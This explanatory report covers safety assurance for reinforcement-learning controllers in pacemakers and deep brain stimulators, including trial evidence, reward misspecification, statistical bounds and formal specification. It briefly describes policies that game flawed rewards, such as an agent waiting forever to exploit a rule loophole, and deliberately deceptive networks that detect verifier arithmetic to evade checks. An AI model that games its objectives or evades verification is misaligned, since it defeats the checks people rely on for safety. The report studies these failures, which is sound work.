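# Safety assurance for learned controllers in implantable medical devices

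## What are learned controllers in implants, and where do they stand today?

An implant is a powered device inside the body that senses, stimulates or delivers a drug. Cardiac pacemakers are the best-known kind. Deep brain stimulators treat Parkinson's disease and other disorders by sending electrical pulses through electrodes deep in the brain. Some implants contain a closed-loop controller, which reads a body signal and sets the next pulse or dose. Engineers normally write these controllers by hand, as a set of rules and timers.

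Researchers have begun to train implant controllers instead of writing their rules by hand. They use reinforcement learning (RL), in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earn the most. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the device senses, and sometimes its memory, to an action. A learned controller runs such a policy. It might suit a patient better than a written rule, or use less battery, but an engineer cannot check it by reading it.

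### The loop and its limits

Every closed-loop stimulator repeats the same cycle, which *Neuromodulation in 2035* (Denison and Morrell, 2022) describes for brain and nerve devices. A sensor picks up electrical activity, or a stand-in such as movement. Software estimates the patient's state from that signal, a control rule determines what to adjust, and the stimulator delivers the pulses. The sensor then records how the organ reacts, and the cycle starts over. When the paper was written, most implanted brain and nerve stimulators ran open-loop, delivering pulses at settings a clinician had chosen.

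Limits on power, size and heat restrict the software an implant can run. According to Denison and Morrell, an implant needs hundreds of microwatts to a few milliwatts, and a typical one should last more than a decade. The rechargeable brain stimulator described in *A New Implantable Closed-Loop Clinical Neural Interface* (Arlotti, Colombo and colleagues, 2021) has a volume of 21 cubic centimetres and weighs 33 grams. An implant must not heat the surrounding tissue by more than about 2 °C, and a surgeon has to replace a non-rechargeable unit when its battery runs down. In *Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*, Nguyen, Josephson and colleagues (2026) derive from these constraints a budget of less than one milliwatt for a controller that is always on. Conventional AI chips for small devices exceed that budget because they draw watts.

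### Pacing two chambers

In a healthy heart, a cluster of cells in the right atrium, one of the two upper chambers, fires first and makes the atria contract. The signal then reaches the atrioventricular (AV) node, which delays it by 150 to 250 milliseconds when the heart is beating about 60 times a minute. From there it spreads through the ventricles, the lower chambers that pump blood out of the heart. In bradycardia the heart beats too slowly, and a pacemaker supplies the missing beats. A dual-chamber pacemaker senses and paces both the right atrium and the right ventricle. It works by timers, which *Show, Don't Tell* (Komp, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) describes.

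The main timer is the lower rate interval, the longest time the device allows between one atrial event and the next, where an event is either a natural beat or a pacing pulse. At a lower rate of 60 beats a minute, the interval is 1,000 milliseconds. The AV interval, from the atrial event to the ventricular one, might take the first 200 milliseconds, and the VA interval would then take the other 800. If either runs out without a natural beat, the device paces the chamber that is due. If a natural beat comes first, it ends the interval early and starts the next. The device must also never pace faster than an upper rate limit, however fast signals arrive from the atrium.

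False signals could upset this timing. The device senses nothing during a blanking period right after each beat or pulse, because the event may have overloaded the device's amplifier. A refractory period covers the time in which the heart muscle recovers. The device still detects signals during this period but does not count them as beats, because they come too early to move blood or may be noise from elsewhere in the heart. Each of these signals restarts the refractory timer.

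### Stimulating the brain

In deep brain stimulation (DBS) for Parkinson's disease, surgeons usually place the electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus or the internal globus pallidus, two small structures in the circuits that control movement. A clinician then sets the amplitude, width and frequency of the electrical pulses. Conventional DBS delivers those pulses continuously, although symptoms rise and fall with medication and sleep.

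The same electrodes can also record local field potentials, the summed activity of the nerve cells around them. In Parkinson's disease, strong rhythms in the beta band tend to accompany stiffness and slowness, and both medication and stimulation reduce them, which makes beta activity a usable feedback signal. Manufacturers define the band differently, at 8–30 Hz in one system and 10–35 Hz in another. Recording this activity is hard because the device has to resolve about one microvolt while its own pulses put more than a volt on the electrodes (Arlotti et al.).

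### Reinforcement learning, one pulse at a time

At every tick of its clock, a pacemaker has three options: pace the atrium, pace the ventricle or do nothing. If the AV interval is 200 milliseconds and that much time has passed since an atrial beat without a ventricular beat, the right option is to pace the ventricle. In RL, the information about the beats and the interval is the *state*, and the three options are the possible *actions*. The training software might give a *reward* of +1 for pacing the ventricle and −1 for either of the other actions. The policy is the current mapping from states to actions. *Exploration* means that the software sometimes picks an action other than the one it currently ranks highest, to observe the result.

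Nguyen and colleagues use a common method, Q-learning, which keeps a score Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The score estimates all the reward still to come, and each new experience corrects it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get, and η sets how far one experience moves the score. Suppose the score for pacing the ventricle starts at 0, the reward is +1, the best score in the next state is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and η is 0.1. The bracket is then 1.45, so the score rises to 0.145. After many such corrections, the policy is to take the action with the highest score. The upper rate limit is not in the formula, so it can affect the result only through the reward.

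Training normally starts on a patient model, a mathematical or simulated stand-in for the organ, because exploration involves wrong guesses and a wrong guess there harms no one. In a patient who depends on the device, a missing pulse can cause fainting, and a pulse delivered while the ventricle is recovering can trigger a dangerous rhythm.

### Four kinds of controller

The useful test of whether an implant learns is what can change after surgery without anyone reprogramming the device. Product names and press releases use "adaptive", "personalized" and "AI-driven" loosely, which can give the impression that commercial implants already learn.

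| Controller | What decides the next pulse | What changes by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings | Values that a clinician programmed | Nothing |
| Hand-written adaptive rule | Thresholds, timers or a formula from engineers, tuned by a clinician | The stimulation |
| Policy trained, then frozen | A mapping that RL produced beforehand | The stimulation |
| Policy that keeps learning | A mapping that RL goes on revising in the patient | The stimulation and the mapping |

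A dual-chamber pacemaker follows a hand-written adaptive rule. The heart's natural beats change the pulses it delivers but never the logic of its timers. A frozen policy, one that has stopped learning, is just as fixed, however complicated it is, so engineers can test the same policy that will run in the patient. If a policy keeps learning, they can test only the version that exists at the time of the test.

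Testing can mean verification or validation. Verification checks a device against its specification, the precise statement of what it must and must not do. Formal verification does this by mathematical proof, for every behaviour of a stated model. Validation gathers evidence that the device meets the needs of real patients. An engineer could prove that a pacemaker never exceeds 120 pulses a minute and still not know whether 120 is tolerable for a patient with narrowed coronary arteries. Even if every patient in a trial did well, some rare sequence of beats could still cause the pacemaker to exceed that limit.

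### What is on the market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved adaptive DBS for Parkinson's disease on 20 February 2025, as an optional feature of the Percept stimulators that Medtronic already sold. Medtronic (2025) had announced European and British approval on 13 January, and the feature had been on sale in Japan since May 2020. At the American launch, Medtronic (2025) reported that more than 40,000 patients had Percept devices, a count that includes patients who don't use the adaptive mode. The software was already installed in the American implants but switched off, and enabling it required no physical change, so patients can start using a new controller years after surgery.

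FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) describes a dual-threshold mode that raises the stimulation amplitude when the 8–30 Hz signal exceeds an upper threshold, lowers it when the signal drops below a lower one, and holds it steady in between. The single-threshold mode raises the amplitude when the signal is above one threshold and lowers it when the signal is below, and it reacts faster. In both modes, the clinician has to set a minimum and a maximum amplitude that are safe for that patient, and a patient who pauses the feature returns to a fixed level of stimulation. The summary lists ten key parameters, few enough for a clinician to keep track of and work out what the device will do.

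The pivotal trial, ADAPT-PD, is the main validation evidence for this rule. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The trial enrolled 68 people who were already stable on conventional DBS. Forty were evaluated in dual-threshold mode and 35 in single-threshold mode, many of them in both. The trial measured "on" time without troublesome dyskinesia, the hours when symptoms are under control and involuntary movements do not bother the patient. The goal was for at least half the participants to avoid losing too much of this time, and 91% did so in dual-threshold mode and 79% in single-threshold mode.

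Those percentages look better than they are because the investigators set the margin for success post hoc, at a loss of less than two hours a day. A participant who lost an hour and a half of good time every day still counted as a success. The average changes are more informative. Medtronic's *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)*, a 2026 overview of the trial, reports a gain of 1.3 hours a day in dual-threshold mode and 0.6 hours in single-threshold mode, and treats only changes above one hour as clinically meaningful. But participants knew when they had switched from conventional to adaptive stimulation, and they recorded the hours themselves in diaries. Medtronic concedes in the overview that it cannot claim superiority. It also reports that 23 of the 68 participants dropped out before the evaluation, largely because of screening criteria and personal reasons.

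The trial's safety results are reassuring for the people who stayed in it. Worsening symptoms and dyskinesias each affected more than a fifth of patients while clinicians were adjusting the settings, and all but one of the stimulation-related problems resolved in that phase. The investigators recorded no serious adverse events from the device through about ten months of follow-up, and 44 of the 45 people evaluated chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. I think this is decent evidence that selected patients can tolerate a simple, bounded rule, and weaker evidence that the rule beats fixed settings.

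Epilepsy has had a closed-loop implant for longer. FDA approved the RNS System, from the California company NeuroPace, on 14 November 2013. A physician programs both the detectors for a patient's abnormal brain activity and the short bursts of pulses that the device delivers when a detector triggers. NeuroPace (2026) reports a median seizure reduction of 82% after three years in a study that enrolled 324 patients. In mid-2026 NeuroPace disclosed that FDA would not approve an extension to generalized epilepsy on the evidence submitted so far.

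FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013) shows how a hand-written rule limits the damage from a mistake. Radio-frequency identification equipment, which reads electronic tags, can disturb the implant's sensing and trigger stimulation without any unusual brain activity. FDA accepted this with a precaution in the labelling, because a false alarm can only release pulses that the physician has already chosen as safe. This argument is weaker for a pacemaker, because an ordinary pulse can do harm if it comes at the wrong moment.

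Newronika, a Milan company that competes with Medtronic in Europe, announced a European certificate for its own adaptive DBS system in July (Newronika, 2026). The device is still investigational in the United States. In the version that Arlotti and colleagues tested in three patients, stimulation amplitude increases linearly with beta power from a minimum to a maximum.

As their makers and FDA describe them, none of these three brain implants chooses its pulses with an RL policy. This finding does not cover other implants on sale. One of the three systems does use machine learning, but not to control the stimulator. In May 2026, NeuroPace announced FDA approval of ECoG Assistant, a model that picks out recordings for a clinician to review. It was developed on 124,450 recordings labelled by specialists.

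Automated insulin pumps are also closed-loop devices, and there is much more experience with them. But patients wear most of them outside the body and can disconnect them, so results from pumps apply to implants only by analogy.

### Where the learned policies are

RL policies for DBS have reached patients in small research trials. The two policies described next have not. Both come from simulation.

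Komp and colleagues trained a pacemaker policy from examples of good and bad pacing. They generated 11,000 simulated traces, covering a healthy heart and five rhythm disorders, and trained a neural network to classify the next pacing action in a trace as correct or incorrect. The network's output then served as the reward for reinforcement learning. The good traces came from an existing rule-based pacemaker model rather than from recordings labelled by doctors. The team also assumed that the sensing circuits deliver clean beats, although pacemakers have blanking and refractory periods because real sensing is not clean.

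The DBS policy of Nguyen and colleagues is more ambitious. After each second of simulated brain activity, it can raise, hold or lower the frequency, pulse width and amplitude of stimulation. The reward is negative when beta power is above a threshold, in proportion to the excess. Below the threshold, the reward is positive and increases as the device uses less current. Hard caps keep each setting within a fixed range, much as a clinician's limits do in Percept. In a simulated circuit of 80 rat neurons, the policy cut beta power by 45.2% and used 80.0% less charge than continuous stimulation. The team also ran a compressed version on a low-power chip at 0.52 milliwatts, which is within the power limit for an implant.

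The network is still far from use in patients. Its saving in charge may not extend battery life. In ADAPT-PD, the single-threshold mode delivered 15% less electrical energy than conventional DBS, but Medtronic still reports a median loss of battery longevity of 4% a year. The network also has nearly 20,000 weights between its layers, judging by the layer sizes, compared with ten key parameters in Percept's rule. Its input is the firing of individual neurons in eight populations across the cortex, thalamus and basal ganglia, while a DBS electrode records only the summed activity of the surrounding tissue.

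## Why does success in training not show that a controller is safe?

A high score at the end of training shows only that the policy earned a lot of one particular reward, on average, in the situations that came up, on one patient model and one computer. A patient needs the device to meet a medical requirement every time, including in situations nobody simulated, in a real body and on a small chip. A controller that scored well can therefore still be unsafe because of the reward, the averaging, the choice of situations, the patient model or the hardware, and fixing a problem with one of these doesn't fix the others.

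### The reward and the medical requirement

Engineers cannot write down everything that matters in a treatment, so they reward a proxy, a simpler quantity that usually correlates with the real objective. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) calls a reward misspecified when the policy that maximizes it does worse on the real objective than some other policy.

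The reward for Nguyen and colleagues' DBS policy depends on beta power and current. It does not account for involuntary movements, although they were a common problem in ADAPT-PD. The policy could therefore earn a nearly perfect reward while a patient's arm moves involuntarily.

A larger network can score better on a flawed reward while doing worse at the real task. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies on nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated tasks: road traffic, pandemic response, a video game and insulin dosing. Performance on the real objective suffered in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. In the traffic task, which rewarded average speed, small networks let a car merge onto the highway, while larger ones held it on the ramp so that the other cars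 could go faster. If the same thing happened with an implant, good behaviour from a small network would be weak evidence that a larger one trained on the same reward would also behave well.

The insulin task, which is simulated and involves no implant, also shows how much a controller's objective depends on who states the requirement. Pan and colleagues treated the patient's health risk as the flawed proxy because it left out the cost of treatment. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the same glucose simulator but treats health risk as the real objective and the cost of insulin as the proxy. Both choices are defensible, and more training could not show which is right.

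Pacemakers look like an easier case because engineers can write many of the requirements as timing rules. In *From Text to Life*, a doctoral thesis on pacemakers and reinforcement learning, Komp (2024) wrote such rules in a formal logic and used software to turn them into the reward. This removes mistakes in translating the rules into a reward, but the reward still omits any requirement that nobody wrote as a rule.

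Komp ran into this on a toy problem. An agent (the learning software) has to cross a grid to a goal without entering a trap. The ground is slippery, so a move goes in the chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side or the other. In one version, Komp banned taking the same move twice in a row and added a "wait" action, which the agent could at first repeat without limit. When chance put the agent on a square between two traps, where every move had at least a one-in-three chance of entering a trap, it waited for ever. The rules required it to reach the goal but set no deadline, so waiting never broke them. Komp then banned consecutive waits, and the behaviour disappeared.

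A pacemaker's rules can have the same loophole. If they only forbid pacing in the refractory period and pacing above the upper rate limit, a device that never paces satisfies them. The lower rate interval closes the loophole by setting a deadline for the next beat. Engineers know to include that rule after decades of building pacemakers, but there may be no such experience with a new therapy. Komp found the missing rule only by watching what the agent did.

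Written rules can also be wrong. In Komp's formal model of a dual-chamber pacemaker, one refractory timer failed to restart after an early ventricular beat. He noticed this in a test run and left it uncorrected because it did not affect his next experiment. A policy trained on a reward derived from that model would learn the same mistake.

### Averages and single cases

Even if the reward correctly labels every event as good or bad, RL can favor a policy with rare, dangerous failures because it maximizes expected reward. Suppose a pacemaker earns +1 for each correct beat and −1 for each wrong one. Policy A makes an isolated, harmless error once in 1,000 beats and averages 0.998. Policy B makes no such errors, but once in 100,000 beats it skips ten beats in a row, and it averages 0.9998. Training therefore selects B. A heart beats about 100,000 times a day, so a patient who depends on policy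 B would go about ten seconds without a beat roughly once a day.

An engineer could raise the penalty for a long pause, which helps with the pauses the engineer has thought of. A family of methods called safe RL goes further and gives harm its own budget. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the usual form:

maximize E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

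R is the reward, C is the cost of a harmful event, d is the budget and E is the average over all possible runs. The constraint therefore limits average harm. If each harmful event has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01, a policy that harms one patient in a hundred at the start satisfies the constraint. The factor γᵗ also gives later events less weight. With γ at 0.9, an event 50 steps ahead counts for about 0.5% of its cost.

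### Learned policies against the best attainable

Researchers usually don't know the best performance a policy could achieve on a task. Komp's thesis is valuable because it used models small enough to calculate this. A model checker, a program that works through every state of a model, computed the highest probability of satisfying the specification that any policy could reach, and Komp compared the learned policy with that figure.

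Komp's single-chamber pacemaker senses and paces only the ventricle, and at each clock tick it either paces or waits. It must pace when a fixed interval passes without a natural beat, and it must ignore beats in the refractory period. The Q-learning algorithm was not given either duration and had to learn both from the reward. Komp built five versions with increasingly fine clocks. At 60 beats a minute, the coarsest has six ticks of 167 milliseconds per beat and the finest has 16 ticks of 62.5 milliseconds.

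| Task | States | Training episodes | Best attainable | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, 6 ticks | 120 | 100,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pacemaker, 8 ticks | 270 | 100,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pacemaker, 10 ticks | 884 | 250,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pacemaker, 14 ticks | 2,882 | 5 million | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pacemaker, 16 ticks | 4,360 | 10 million | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 × 4 grid, no time limit | 311 | 300,000 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
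| 4 × 4 grid, 60-step limit | 138,286 | 75 million | 0.388 | 0.313 |
| 5 × 5 grid, 60-step limit | 289,320 | 15 million | 0.996 | 0.788 |

On the four smaller pacemakers, Q-learning satisfied the specification with probability 1.00. On the largest, the probability was 0.00, although a policy that achieves 1.00 exists. The largest pacemaker differs only slightly from one on which Q-learning succeeded, with a clock tick about 9 milliseconds shorter and a refractory period one tick longer. An engineer could not have predicted the failure from the first four results.

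The shortfall is smaller on the grid. With a limit of 60 steps on the 4 × 4 grid, the learned policy reached the goal within the rules with probability 0.313, while the best possible probability was 0.388. On the 5 × 5 grid, a policy could succeed almost every time, but the learned one failed about one time in five. Without the time limit, training on the 4 × 4 grid found the best possible policy, which still fails 22% of the time, so even an optimal policy can be unsafe if the situation allows nothing better.

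Dole, Gupta and colleagues, who first published these results in 2021 in *Event-Triggered and Time-Triggered Duration Calculus for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the weaker policies were still learning and should match the attainable values given more time. Theory partly supports this. For a finite model and suitable step sizes, the scores in Q-learning converge to the correct ones. But the theorem describes the limit of endless training, so it guarantees nothing about the policy an engineer has after stopping at ten million episodes. Dole and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can bound the number of episodes in advance when the model is unknown, and that learned designs still need rigorous verification and validation.

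### Situations that never came up

Tabular Q-learning keeps a separate score for every combination of state and action, which is one reason it struggles as the number of states grows. Komp later trained neural networks on the harder dual-chamber pacemaker, using the reward learned from examples of good and bad pacing, and this worked much better. He ran a trained policy for two million steps in each heart condition and saw no wrong or missing paces. He also drew a diagram of every state transition that occurred and found it correct by inspection. All the trained policies gave the same diagram.

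That is good evidence about the situations in the runs, but the diagram contains only transitions that occurred in them. Komp tried to widen the coverage by training on a heart with random timing, but random sampling rarely produces a specific long sequence. If each beat can fall on any of 16 ticks with equal probability, one particular sequence of ten beats turns up about once in a trillion attempts. A diseased heart can produce such a sequence repeatedly, because its beats follow from a physical cause. Komp's list of simulated disorders also lacks atrial fibrillation, in which the atria fire fast and irregularly. He warns in the thesis that a trained agent may choose wrongly in situations outside its training.

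The best recent measurement of this effect comes from Kwon and colleagues, who tested eight safe-RL algorithms on simulated patients with diabetes. The policies recommended insulin doses and meals to the patient rather than controlling an implant. For each type of diabetes and age group, the team trained a policy on one simulated patient and tested it on nine others whose bodies absorb and respond to insulin differently. The main measure was time in range, the share of time with blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

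Seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in range on the new patients, or about two to three hours a day. Constrained Policy Optimization, for example, fell from 87.3% to 76.7%. The team's two safety targets were at least 80% of time in range and a score below 5 on an index of dangerous glucose levels. On average, each of the seven algorithms met both targets on the training patients and missed both on the new ones. The eighth did not get worse, but it had performed poorly from the start, with under 40% of time in range in both groups.

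Training on a single patient is a harsh test, and a manufacturer would train on many more. The drop may also be partly due to test length, since the tests ran for seven simulated days and training episodes lasted one. Even so, the result is a concern for safe RL, because these algorithms explicitly limited harm during training and the limits did not hold for a new patient.

Learned controllers do not always degrade like this. *Deep Learning Model Predictive Control for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (2025) describes a DBS controller that chooses stimulation using a neural network's predictions of beta activity. In simulations with patient recordings, it beat the alternatives even when the network was trained without data from the test patient, and it also beat a simpler linear controller fitted to that patient. The comparison measured control of beta activity, though, so the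 result is stronger evidence about average performance than about rare harmful pulses.

### What a run without failures establishes

A natural reply is to test for longer. Statistics gives a precise answer about how long. Suppose a device fails with probability p on each beat, independently of the others. The chance of n beats without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean record solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and for large n that gives

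p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

When no failures occur in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. ADAPT-PD recorded no serious adverse events from the device. If each of the 45 people evaluated counts as one trial, the true rate of such events could still be as high as 3/45, or about one patient in 15.

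Komp's run of two million steps without an error gives an upper bound of 1.5 errors per million steps. The thesis equates the run with about 56 days of operation, but each step would then last 2.4 seconds, longer than a heartbeat, so the step count is the more reliable figure. Even at one step per heartbeat, the bound would allow an error about once a week.

A tester needs about 3 billion beats without a failure to bound the failure rate at one in a billion beats. At 100,000 beats a day, that takes 30,000 days, or about 82 years. A single failure raises the total to about 4.7 billion beats. The standard is reasonable because even at one failure per billion beats, devices in a million patients would together fail about 100 times a day.

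A thousand patients could supply 3 billion beats in a month, but the calculation holds only if the trials are independent, they all carry the same risk and the policy never changes. Beats in a patient don't reliably meet any of these conditions. Each beat affects the next, and a fever or a new drug can alter every beat for days. Patients also differ from one another, so when a failure depends on a rhythm that only some patients have, the number of patients matters far more than the number of beats. Suppose 1% of patients have a rhythm that makes the controller fail. Forty-five patients followed for ten years without a failure would supply over 16 billion beats, and the formula would put the failure rate below one in 5 billion. Yet there is a 64% chance that none of the 45 has the dangerous rhythm.

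*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups, where the bound is much looser. If a rhythm disorder accounts for 1% of the beats in a test, the upper bound on the failure rate during that disorder is 100 times the overall bound. The test therefore gives the weakest evidence about rare disorders, where the policy's safety is most in doubt because it has had the least training on them.

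Any change to the policy weakens the statistical evidence for its safety, because the earlier heartbeats were recorded with a different controller. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019) make this point about cars, aircraft and trains in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*. They consider a purely statistical case for safety intractable, and they stress that even a slight modification would mean starting the certification again. If a policy kept learning in the patient, the count of heartbeats would have to restart with every update. A frozen policy has a milder version of this problem as the patient's disease progresses.

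### The patient model and the patient

A simulator can produce 3 billion heartbeats without putting anyone at risk. The bound then holds for the patient model, and it applies to real patients only to the extent that the model behaves like them.

Komp's single-chamber heart model is a short program that schedules the next natural beat at a random time. Every pacing pulse resets the schedule, as if every pulse made the heart contract. In a patient, a pulse can fail to do so, for instance because the electrode has shifted. The model never produces this failure, so the policy never learns how to respond to it, and more training would not help. The model also leaves out blanking periods.

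Another problem with brain models is that a simulator can expose signals that no implant could record. The network of Nguyen and colleagues, for example, reads the firing of individual neurons. *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation* (2025) addresses this by restricting the policy to measures that can also be obtained in living tissue, such as beta power in the globus pallidus. But the policy still trains on a brain-on-chip model of the basal ganglia and thalamus, so the response to each pulse comes from the model. Part of the motivation is to let training continue in the patient after implantation. This would correct errors in the model, but the patient would be exposed to those errors in the process.

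### The trained network and the chip

Training usually takes place on a large computer with precise arithmetic. An implant has less than a milliwatt of power available, so engineers compress the network, often by quantization, which stores its numbers with fewer digits. Suppose the trained network scores pacing at 0.503 and waiting at 0.501, so it paces. If the chip stores scores in steps of 1/128, both become 0.5, and the decision depends on how the software breaks ties. If near-ties are rare, this would hardly affect average performance in a test, but the patient may need a pulse at one of them.

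Rounding can also undermine a mathematical proof about the network. Computers round after each operation, so the order of operations can change a result. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents techniques that use such errors to find cases where two verification programs were wrong. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built deliberately deceptive networks that detect the precision and order of the arithmetic on the machine they run on and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. An ordinary pacing policy has no such hidden trigger, but a proof about the trained network still does not automatically cover the version on the implant's chip.

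Evidence from DBS simulations is more encouraging about ordinary performance. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Controller for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (2025) reports that its policy kept its performance after quantization. In *Bandit Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation*, Gupta, Carter and colleagues (2026) argue that most deep networks for DBS are too demanding for implant hardware, although the compressed network of Nguyen and colleagues suggests that this does not rule out every deep policy. Gupta and colleagues propose a bandit algorithm, which tries out stimulation settings and favours those that have worked best so far. In a simulated brain, it suppressed beta activity better than deep RL while using less stimulation power. It needs no prior training, so all of its trial and error would take place in the patient after surgery.

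Simulation also differs from real use in timing, because a simulated heart can pause while the policy computes its next action and a real heart cannot. Komp describes a case in which a natural beat arrives just as the pacemaker is due to pace, and the device paces anyway. He considers adding a last check before the pulse, but a beat could still fall between the check and the pulse, and he sees no practical way to remove that risk entirely. Hand-written pacemakers have the same risk, and slower computation leaves more time for a beat to be missed. A network that was correct at every simulated tick can therefore still deliver its pulse too late on the chip.

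## How can medical requirements be written so that software can check them?

Software can check a controller only against a requirement with one exact meaning, and English sentences rarely have one. "Pace the ventricle at the lower rate" does not specify which beats restart the count, or whether a signal in the refractory period restarts it. Engineers remove this ambiguity by translating the sentence into a logical formula or an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them as events occur.

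### The 2007 specification

Much of the research on pacemakers starts from the same English text, Boston Scientific's *PACEMAKER System Specification* (2007), which describes a generic dual-chamber pacemaker. The company released it for teaching and for demonstrating formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software. It did not vouch for the specification's safety or its use in any product. A laboratory at McMaster University in Canada hosted a research challenge based on the text. A 2018 review of formal methods in medical devices counted 48 papers on pacemakers.

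Dole, Gupta and colleagues report in *Correct-by-Construction Reinforcement Learning of Cardiac Pacemakers from Duration Calculus Requirements* (2023) that the company removed its proprietary algorithms from the text before releasing it, and left only the general intention of those features. A design could therefore meet every requirement in the text and still lack functions that a commercial pacemaker has.

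Translating even this reduced text proved hard, as the attempts Komp reviews in his thesis show. Gomes and Oliveira used a language with no built-in way to state time limits, and their version has no blanking or refractory periods. Méry and Singh found that proofs alone were not enough, and had to run the model to find deadlocks, states in which the device gets stuck. Larson's translation looks complete, but he did not verify the final model. Jiang and colleagues got furthest by skipping logic and drawing the automata by hand. They verified features as complex as detecting a fast rhythm that the pacemaker itself keeps going.

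### From a sentence to an automaton

One of Komp's requirements for a single-chamber pacemaker reads: "The pacemaker shall pace the ventricle at the end of the V-V Interval." The V-V interval is the time from one ventricular event to the next. It restarts at every pace and at every natural beat outside the refractory period, and the lower rate sets its length. At 60 beats a minute, with a clock that ticks every 100 milliseconds, it lasts ten ticks.

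Duration calculus, a logic for statements about stretches of time, can describe a correct paced interval like this:

(⌈VS⌉• ∨ ⌈VP⌉•) ⌢ (⌈¬VS ∧ ¬VP⌉ ∧ ℓ = 10) ⌢ ⌈VP⌉•

VS is a valid natural beat that the device senses in the ventricle, and VP is a ventricular pace. The symbols ∨, ∧ and ¬ stand for "or", "and" and "not". A dot marks a single moment, while brackets without a dot mean that the condition holds throughout a stretch of time. ℓ is the length of the stretch, and ⌢, called "chop", joins one stretch to the next. The formula therefore describes a beat or a pace, then ten ticks with neither, then a pace.

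An automaton can check the rule by counting. It starts in state 0 after a beat or a pace and advances one state for every quiet tick. A natural beat returns it to state 0. At the tenth tick, only a pace is correct, and a pace also returns the automaton to state 0. If the device paces early or fails to pace at the tenth tick, the automaton enters an error state and stays there. A program can run any recording through the automaton and check whether it reaches the error state.

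The formula in Komp's thesis differs from this one only in having "or" instead of "and" between ¬VS and ¬VP. A beat and a pace hardly ever fall on the same tick, so "no beat or no pace" is almost always true, even when a natural beat occurs during the interval. A device could therefore pace half a second after a healthy beat and still match the pattern. This is probably a misprint, because the full specification in the thesis has "and" in the same role. But the wrong version looks as plausible as the right one, so a reader would notice the error only by working out what the formula permits.

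### Clocks and stopwatches

Komp's translation tool made a separate state for every tick, which fixed the pacing rate when the automaton was built, so he could not model rate response, in which a pacemaker speeds up when the patient exercises. A timed automaton avoids this by using clocks, variables that grow as time passes. A transition can reset a clock to zero or compare it with a number, and an engineer can change a pacing rate by changing that number. For the lower rate, a clock x resets at every valid ventricular event, and the device paces when x reaches 1,000 milliseconds. For an upper rate of 130 beats a minute, the device may pace only when x is at least 462 milliseconds.

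Timed automata can express deadlines and minimum gaps, which covers most of basic pacing. They are poor at adding up interrupted periods. Suppose a cardiologist wants a patient with narrowed coronary arteries to spend at most ten minutes in an hour paced above 110 beats a minute. The fast pacing may come in many short episodes, and a clock that can only run or restart cannot total them. A stopwatch automaton has clocks that can also pause, so one of them can run during each episode and hold its value in between. Duration calculus puts the rule in a line, with time in minutes:

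ℓ = 60 ⇒ ∫Fast ≤ 10

The integral is the total time for which "Fast" was true. A similar operator, Σ, counts how often something happened.

This extra power makes requirements harder to check. Engineers need to know whether an automaton accepts any behaviour at all, which is called the emptiness problem. If the automaton for a set of requirements accepts no behaviour, the requirements contradict each other and no device can meet them. If an automaton describes every way a device could break a rule and accepts no behaviour, the device cannot break that rule. An algorithm can always solve the emptiness problem for timed automata, but the problem is undecidable for stopwatch automata, which means that no algorithm can give a correct answer in every case. Checking whether a duration calculus formula can ever be true is also undecidable.

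### Why pacing requirements are easier

Dole and colleagues avoid the problem by using the heart's rhythm. Every atrial beat or pace restarts the pacemaker's timing obligations, and every timer has a maximum length. They therefore evaluate their formulas only over bounded traces, which are recordings with a fixed number of events.

The method builds the automaton for a formula from automata for its parts. For a chop, it tries every point where the first stretch could end and the second begin. For an integral, a stopwatch runs while the condition holds, and the automaton compares the total with the limit at the end. Because the trace has a fixed length, every step leads forwards, so the automaton is acyclic (it has no loops).

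An automaton without loops has a finite number of paths. Each path can be written as a list of true-or-false conditions and simple inequalities about waiting times, such as t₁ + t₃ > 2. The automaton accepts some behaviour exactly when at least one list has a solution, so the question of whether it accepts any behaviour is decidable. The question is also NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the formula.

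How far this applies to years of pacing depends on how far each heartbeat can be checked separately from the next. Komp points out that repeated signals can keep restarting the blanking and refractory periods until these run past the end of the interval, leaving obligations to be met in the next beat. A longer trace covers more of these carryovers, but no fixed length covers an unlimited run of them.

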